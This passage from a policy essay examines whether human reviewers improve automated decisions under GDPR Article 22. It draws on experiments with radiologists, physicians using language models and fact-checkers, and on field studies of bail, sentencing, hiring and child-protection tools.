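- about the person: that she knows what to do, that she is able to do it, and that her intentions fit the role.

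Poland's job centres illustrate several of these problems. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Officially, advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many let notices through without proper review.

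In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They accuse vendors and commentators of using it, as others use greenwashing, to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The phrase fits a remotely controlled robot, whose sensors send information to an operator who sends instructions back, but a benefits decision has no such return path. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" also means telling her things without expecting her to act.

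They suggest asking what effect the human has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence for it. This test is useful for judging a sales brochure, but it matters less for a statute like Article 22, which doesn't use the word "loop". Whether Article 22 applies depends on what the reviewer can change.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that if an agency had enough staff to review every decision faithfully, those staff could make the decisions themselves. He also points out that on social networks, software chooses which posts moderators see, so they cannot correct its mistakes on posts it never flags.

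The claim about staffing depends on the review share, which is the time a person needs to review a machine's work on a case, divided by the time a person needs to do the case alone. If an official takes 30 minutes to decide a housing claim and 6 minutes to review one properly, the review share is 20%, and the agency still saves most of her time. If proper review takes 27 minutes, the agency saves almost no time and will be tempted to accept less careful review.

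### The case for letting the machine decide

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that the evidence for automation is strong in medicine, transport and public administration, yet legislators insist most on a human where the stakes are highest. She blames a double standard, in which legislators look at the machine's failures but seldom compare them with how often people fail at the same task.

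She wants them to compare the machine with the human on six points: performance, scale and access, opacity, how easily others can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She argues that if the machine does better, people should have a right to demand it and organisations should have a duty to use it. She also argues that the law should even prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

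Lobel's leading example is a 2023 California bill that would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Supporters presented it as a safety measure and protection for the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes because a person who can override the truck might make the road more dangerous. She takes job losses seriously but wants governments to address them separately, through retraining, taxation and social welfare, so that they do not distort the judgement about safety.

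She is right that a machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with the human rate, but some of her evidence is weaker than this principle. She cites a figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The figure doesn't measure how many crashes self-driving vehicles would cause, and Green objects that blaming drivers hides the role of carmakers and traffic engineers.

Her aviation example has a similar weakness. Airliners must use autopilot to fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation. She calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule, but the pilots are still in the cockpit. She also cites a child welfare study in which algorithmic tools improved caseworkers' decisions. That result supports giving caseworkers a tool more than it supports replacing caseworkers.

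Technology companies make a narrower, commercial case for loosening Article 22. The *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Digital Omnibus Regulation* (2026) from the lobby group CCIA Europe supports the Commission's wording on contracts because it would stop courts from treating automation as a last resort rather than a legitimate way to be efficient.

CCIA Europe also wants a narrower definition of "similarly significant" effects, so that companies do not have to pay for compliance for low-risk uses. The article would still cover decisions that settle someone's legal status, rights or entitlements, but it would cover other decisions only if they had a "prolonged and structural" impact, such as systemic financial exclusion. A single refused credit application might then fall outside it, although the GDPR's preamble gives such a refusal as an example of a significant effect.

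Nobody in this dispute has convincingly estimated the cost of the article. Rijo mentions a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole Digital Omnibus, including cookies and industrial data. Human review still adds salary costs and delays. Economists have also modelled how much output an economy loses when it must keep people in the process.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Lobel compares a machine with a person, but most review requirements combine the two. Crootof and colleagues use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the assumption that the pair will have the strengths of both. The name comes from the lists that engineers used to draw up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Machines are fast and consistent, while people are flexible and understand context, so a policymaker who sees that a model handles unusual cases badly adds a person to handle them.

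It is a mistake to treat the two lists as independent. A caseworker may be good at unusual cases because she spends her days interviewing claimants. If the agency automates the interviews and shows her only a score and a summary, she loses the knowledge that made her review useful. The combination can then have the weaknesses of both, with the caseworker slowing decisions down and her biases making them less consistent. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers expected pilots to deal with whatever the flight software could not. The pilots had too little training and information to do so, and two aircraft crashed.

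An official who reviews a model's decisions reduces errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong and the official working alone would get 200 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 230 claims, and she will be right on 40 of them and the model on 190. The agency makes 50 errors if she always defers to the model and 200 if she always overrides it. But if she overrides it on 30 of the 40 claims where she is right and on only 20 of the 190 where she is wrong, the total falls to 40.

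So a reviewer who is much less accurate than the model can still improve on it if she can tell when to insist on her own answer. This partly answers Bainbridge's irony, but the condition is hard to meet, because the official in this example is wrong in more than four out of five disagreements.

Crootof and colleagues advise regulating the person and the machine as one system, including the interface and the organisation around the reviewer, as regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors. They belong to neither camp. They disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms, and they accept that human-machine teams sometimes work, as chess teams did for a time.

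### What defenders can reply

Defenders of mandatory review can accept most of the evidence about bad review and conclude that the law should demand better review, as the EDPS does. It draws on earlier research to set four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, be free to disagree, and have intentions that fit the role. It assigns much of the responsibility for meeting these conditions to the organisation, which must give reviewers enough time and not punish them for overriding the system.

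The reply works well for some of the failures above. Employers chose to forbid changes in Poland and to set targets that rewarded volume in Australia, and a law could prohibit both. The reply works less well for automation bias, which persists among trained people who have been told to check. Green treats both kinds of failure as evidence that human oversight does not work, but only automation bias suggests that better rules would not help much. He allows that design may reduce even this bias somewhat, for example by making reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's.

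EDRi fears that the Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would reduce human intervention to a formality. If Green is right, it is often a formality already. That could be a reason to strengthen the article, but it also means that EDRi can't assume the current text protects people.

The other reply is that average accuracy does not settle what an individual is owed. Suppose a model wrongly decides 50 claims in 1,000 and the staff would wrongly decide 80. If 40 of the model's 50 errors fall on the 100 claimants who sublet their homes, those claimants face a 40% error rate, although the overall rate is 5%. Lobel could meet this point by comparing error rates for each group, but that would not answer the argument from dignity. Clyde thinks that people who ask for a human really want decisions that someone can justify to them, although he doubts that current forms of review provide this.

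But the claimants whose cases the staff would get wrong are individuals too. In this example, keeping the staff in charge means 30 more wrong decisions, and those claimants could fairly ask why the agency rejected the more accurate method. What each person is owed is therefore not automatically a reason to prefer human decision-makers. It supports them more clearly if the agency can use the model and still give a proper hearing to anyone who objects.

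Some of this disagreement is moral, and no experiment will resolve it. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- How many wrong outputs do reviewers correct, and how many right ones do they spoil?
- Do officials and managers who are free to overrule a model at work know when to do it?
- When the law requires meaningful review, do organisations provide it, or do they add a signature?
- Do agencies adopt worse systems because a reviewer is there to reassure the public? Green's second step depends on this, and he supports it with examples rather than measurements.
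- How much does review cost, and does the money keep skilled people in work?

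## Whether reviewers catch errors in experiments

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant housing benefit, three numbers determine whether a reviewer reduces errors. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate and f her false override rate. She leaves a share 1 − d of the machine's errors in place and spoils a share f of its right decisions, so the error rate after review is

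e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if this is lower than e, which means that

e > f / (d + f)

For the reviewer in the earlier example, with a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%, the break-even error rate is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. If the model gets 10% of claims wrong, she reduces the error rate to 7.7%. If the agency buys a better model that gets only 2% wrong, the same reviewer, working as before, raises the error rate to 3.94%. Because a reviewer who reduces errors with a weak model can add them with a strong one, evidence from weak models is a poor guide to whether review is still worthwhile.

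The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, but one may be worse than the other. If the reviewer sees only refusals, and a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful award, the break-even rate falls to about 1.2%, and she is worth having even with the better model.

It also assumes that d and f stay the same when the model changes. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. But a reviewer who trusts the model more will probably also spoil fewer right outputs. The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of f to d, so halving both does not change it. To improve that rate, she has to get better at telling right outputs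 from wrong ones, and intervening more or less often does not achieve that by itself.

### Giving people the chance to adjust

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether letting people change an output improves it. They asked 292 people, mostly students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants chose between estimates from a statistical model and estimates from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

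The unchanged estimates were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, and those that participants could adjust were off by 18.0, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't just rubber-stamping them, but they had trouble choosing which ones to change. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with the largest errors and 64% of the others. When they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they tended to change it by less.

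This is understandable, since the participants saw the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well, both the model and the participants probably predicted too low a result. A caseworker who sees only the model's inputs is in much the same position as these participants, though one who can telephone the claimant is better placed to catch errors.

Participants chose the model over the equally accurate human 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them. This gives some support to Green's argument that the promise of a human overseer helps flawed algorithms win acceptance, although a student choosing a source of estimates is in a very different position from an agency buying software.

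*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines whether reviewers prevent discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, either alone or with advice from one of two models. The "fair" model did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" model used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

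The professionals followed both models to the same extent. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic one led them to discriminate against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab's (2025) summary of the study concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

But even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by following the advice. The advice still shifted their choices in whatever direction it pointed.

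The experiment tested participants' willingness to override a bad recommendation as much as their ability to recognise one. Participants earned more when the applicants they chose performed better, and the generic model predicted performance better than the fair one. In follow-up interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A law that penalised discrimination might change that, but it could not help reviewers who were unable to recognise a bad recommendation.

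### Accepting wrong outputs

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes that automation bias can cause into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Most of the experiments in this section concern errors of commission, which are easier to study because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

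*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

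Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations had no errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which means that many physicians followed bad advice they were free to ignore.

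The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. The average scores also don't measure how often physicians caught the planted errors, because they include cases without them.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

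The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases and that the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right. Dratsch and colleagues' figures allow a similar estimate if a wrong rating after a right suggestion counts as a false override.

| Reviewers | Model's error rate | Detection rate | False override rate | Break-even error rate |
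|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 25% | 19% | 43% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Physicians using CORA | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 24% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than someone who accepted every suggestion, by little more than a percentage point. The physicians using CORA gained a lot from it, but they would have scored 87.5% if they had copied its answers. An AI can help doctors even if they don't improve on its answers, but the case for requiring human review to catch errors depends on that improvement.

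These estimates come from small studies of exam-like tasks, and the AI in the mammogram study was simulated. But they suggest that the 3% false override rate in the benefits example is too low for hard cases. Checking whether a claimant's recorded income matches her payslip is much easier than rating a mammogram, so an official might well do better.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI advice to judge whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells. Across 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one 38 times, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the failure rates for mammograms. The experts corrected a wrong judgement after seeing the AI's advice only 29 times, so changing their minds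 made their judgements about the threshold slightly less accurate overall.

### Discounting good advice

Reviewers can also give good advice too little weight, which raises the false override rate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to diagnose patients from chest X-rays, with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Because most chest conditions have no definitive test, the study measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, but access to the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did.

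The radiologists adjusted their assessments towards the AI's predictions, but by too little. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. Predictions made with high confidence helped, but uncertain ones did harm.

A simple model of how people combine evidence can measure the discounting. It expresses a probability p as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits the equation

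log-odds of final judgement = b × AI's log-odds + c × person's own log-odds

If the AI's evidence and a radiologist's own evidence are independent, a rational person gives each a weight of 1, setting aside how common the condition is. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 and the AI's 0.26, about a quarter of what it should have been.

Amateurs seem to make a different mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. The same equation gave weights of 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for the participants' own evidence, which means they gave the AI slightly too little weight and were far too confident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were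 true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

The radiologists and the amateurs both stuck to their own view too often, but the radiologists would need training on how good the AI is, and the amateurs on how often they themselves are wrong.

The same reviewers can also both reject good advice and accept bad advice. Physicians who had been wrong switched to CORA's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and physicians who had been right resisted its wrong answer 64.6% of the time. In these cases, about a third of the good advice was therefore rejected and about a third of the bad advice accepted. A general instruction to be more sceptical would probably lead physicians to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

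### Reviewing stronger models

If the formula is right, reviewers should add less as models improve, and some medical trials fit that pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

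Later trials found clearer benefits for doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient care tasks in a 2025 trial, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve on that result when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better.

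The fact-checking study compares a weak and a strong model more directly. GPT-4o alone classified 73.3% of statements correctly, and the researchers estimate that accuracy would rise to 74.1% if a person saw its assessment and had the final say. In August 2026 they repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly, but they estimate that giving a person the final say would reduce accuracy to 83.0%.

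The figure for people reviewing Sol is a prediction, because nobody has run that experiment. It assumes that people would respond to a given level of confidence from Sol as they did to the same level from GPT-4o. They might trust a newer model more, in which case the loss would be smaller. Sol's true accuracy is also probably higher than 86.4%, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

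People were still predicted to do slightly better than Sol on the 13.9% of statements where Sol's confidence was lowest, which matters for proposals to review only selected cases. On the rest, requiring a person to make the final decision would lower accuracy unless people became more willing to defer to Sol.

### Explanations, training and time

Explanations do not always help reviewers notice when a machine is wrong, though legislators often hope they will. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fully restore their accuracy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation from a benefits model would meet that condition if it pointed to a particular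 payslip, but probably not if it listed numerical weights.

CORA's citations, which were meant to make checking easy, could also mislead physicians. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer had already persuaded them. Still, a reviewer who checks only that a citation looks relevant may miss the error and believe the check was thorough.

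*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports more optimistic findings from an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases. Some radiologists worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

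Their data on overrides barely support that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model was right, but not in the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong. The risk is clearer with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

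The evidence on training is also discouraging, though incomplete. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure how much the course helped.

Experience helped in the mammogram study, but even very experienced radiologists misread most of the wrongly labelled images. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased answers sharply reduced the gains. So the people who benefit most from a model may also be least able to review its answers.

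Warnings seem to work for some weaknesses but not others. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its maths. Some said they already trusted its maths, and some mentioned the time limit. The article also notes that lawyers keep filing documents with material invented by AI, although judges have repeatedly warned them to check. Researchers have tested doctors by giving them deliberately wrong outputs, but similar trials with lawyers seem to be lacking.

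Telling reviewers which outputs to doubt is more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the confidence interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9). The physicians still made the decisions, but the other models helped them find the errors.

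Review time matters partly because people choose how much effort to give each case. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. This is sensible if the AI's confidence is justified, but it means people check its most confident errors the least. In the tumour study, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the resulting misjudgements appeared to become larger.

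Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support harmed participants' judgements more when they saw it before judging for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* also lists deciding first as one of the methods that reduce over-reliance.

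The drawback is the extra work, since the review share rises to around 100% if a housing official must decide a claim before she sees the model's decision. Deciding first also does little to help an overconfident reviewer, who may stick to her own answer once she has written it down.

### From the laboratory to a legal duty

A legal duty applies to an organisation as well as to the reviewer. Experimenters decide how many cases participants see, how long they have and what information they get, whereas managers decide this in a benefits agency. An experiment can estimate how well people review under given conditions, but it cannot show whether a statute would lead an agency to provide those conditions.

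Experiments also cannot easily reproduce the consequences of a reviewer's mistakes. A participant who accepts a wrong diagnosis in a written case harms nobody, while an official who wrongly refuses a claim may have to defend her decision before a tribunal. That prospect could make her more careful, but it could also make her more reluctant to override the model if she expects to be blamed for her own mistakes and not for the model's. Studies of judges, managers and caseworkers at work are better evidence of how such consequences affect reviewers.

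Planted errors are also much more common than real ones should be. In the trials with ChatGPT, half of the recommendations shown to some physicians were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study. If a model gets 2% of claims wrong, an official may review fifty before she sees an error, and her attention may have drifted by then. Reviewers could therefore catch a smaller share of errors in routine work than in experiments. But experiments could also underestimate how well reviewers do, because researchers often choose hard cases and plausible errors, while some real errors are obvious, such as a claim filed under the wrong person's name.

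The experiments differ most from real reviews in the information available to the reviewer. In most of them, the reviewer had roughly the same information as the machine. A claimant who asks for human intervention can tell the official that her hours were cut last month or that the flagged bank account belongs to her sister. The radiologists who received a clinical history made better diagnoses, which suggests that new information may help reviewers more than another look at the same data. So the experiments are stronger evidence against having an official re-read the model's inputs than against giving claimants a hearing.

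An article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that the EU require a randomised trial of human oversight for each high-risk use of AI, and bar any system whose biases reviewers could not prevent. Its author had found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The proposed trials would measure the detection and false override rates for a particular system and its actual reviewers. Rates from radiology cannot be assumed to hold for housing benefit. But an agency would have to repeat the trial whenever it bought a better model or gave its reviewers more cases, because either change could move the error rate across the break-even point.

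## What happened when officials and managers could overrule a model

Field studies follow people who use a model's advice at work, where a mistake can jail a defendant or leave a child in danger. Hardly any of these studies test a human review requirement, because in most of the settings an agency or employer introduced a tool and left the decision with the staff who had always made it. Many of the studies also compare staff who have a tool with staff who do not, which can show whether the tool helps staff but not whether staff using the tool do better than the tool alone.

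### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers usually know the right answer to every case in an experiment, but at work it may never emerge. If a bail judge releases a defendant, court records later show whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again. If the judge detains him, nobody learns what he would have done, so the data can't show whether the detention was unnecessary. Employers likewise don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

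Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which can make it impossible to tell whether judges did better than an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges under two extreme assumptions about detained defendants: that all would have behaved well if released, and that all would have reoffended or missed court. Depending on the assumption, from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. To get a more useful figure, researchers have to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

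### Bail

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

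A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, which reveals nothing about her accuracy. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

A positive result means her overrides made decisions less accurate. The second rate includes some defendants whom she detained, so the researchers had to estimate it. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those she released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The line's value at that point estimates the misconduct rate if the whole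 group had been released. The extrapolation is short where many judges already released almost everyone.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges, beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the 2025 journal version. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those six reliably, so a court could not easily use this method to decide whose overrides to trust.

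A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced less favourable results for the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases before a single judge. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool based on age and criminal history, recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge saw the recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

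Random assignment partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. The records show when the judge releases someone who offends, but not when she demands bail from someone who would have behaved without it. However, the number of defendants who would behave if released should be about the same in both groups, even though nobody knows what that number is. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. With the PSA, the judge releases 600 who behave and 100 who offend. Without it, she releases 580 who behave and 120 who offend. If 800 in each group would have behaved, she makes 100 + 200 = 300 errors with the PSA and 120 + 220 = 340 without it. If only 750 would have behaved, the totals are 250 and 290, so the difference is still 40.

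In the real trial, the PSA did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The judge agreed with it in about 76% of cases when she could see it and 70% when she could not. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect.

The PSA never decided a case alone, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits on its performance. Still, they found that relying on it alone would have meant cash bail for more people who did not need it than under the judge's decisions. Its overall error rate for new violent crime was also higher than the judge's. A large language model they tested also did worse than the judge.

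The results from the two places are less contradictory than they look. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Because new violent crime occurred in only about 5% of cases, whichever of them chooses bail more often will also choose it unnecessarily more often, even if both are equally good at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. The PSA's main fault in Dane County may therefore be that its threshold is too strict, which a county can change without having anyone review individual cases. The Dane County judge may also be one of the skilled minority.

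*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses the Dane County trial to argue that a judge's response to a tool depends partly on the experiment's design. If so, the trial's result may not hold in a court that shows judges the score in every case. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a later randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to assess and improve the tool.

Kentucky introduced a tool to reform bail, but judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The tool widened the racial gap in releases without increasing their total number.

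### Sentencing

Virginia judges could depart from a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but that adopting it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The 2019 version reported that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson's abstract for *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021) adds that judges were explicitly told that the tool was meant to lower the prison population.

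Stevenson and Doleac attribute the disappointing results partly to judges' discretion, but also suggest that the judges had aims other than preventing crime. The law lets bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that raises misconduct is a worse decision. A sentencing judge may also weigh blame. If she gives a nineteen-year-old with a high risk score a short sentence because she thinks him less culpable, her override may increase reoffending without being a mistake.

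### Hiring

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call centre jobs. Applicants took an online test that rated 48% of them green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a higher rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

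The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, which matters to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. Among 445 managers, the researchers compared those at the same location. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people that manager hired stayed for 6–7% less time. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

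Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no evidence that exceptions raised it.

The firms did not assign discretion at random, and the data do not include job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer, hiring a yellow one looks like an exception even though the manager followed the test. As a check, the researchers looked at applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that many exceptions were mistakes, but they don't cover applicants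 whom the firms never hired.

### Child protection

Human judgement does better in child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

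De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a fault in this tool as the basis for their study. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Staff had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which probably helped.

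The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model was meant to produce, though that intended score could itself be mistaken about the child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the intended ones, so the fault seldom tested staff severely. The study is therefore good evidence that staff can notice the effects of faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a working model.

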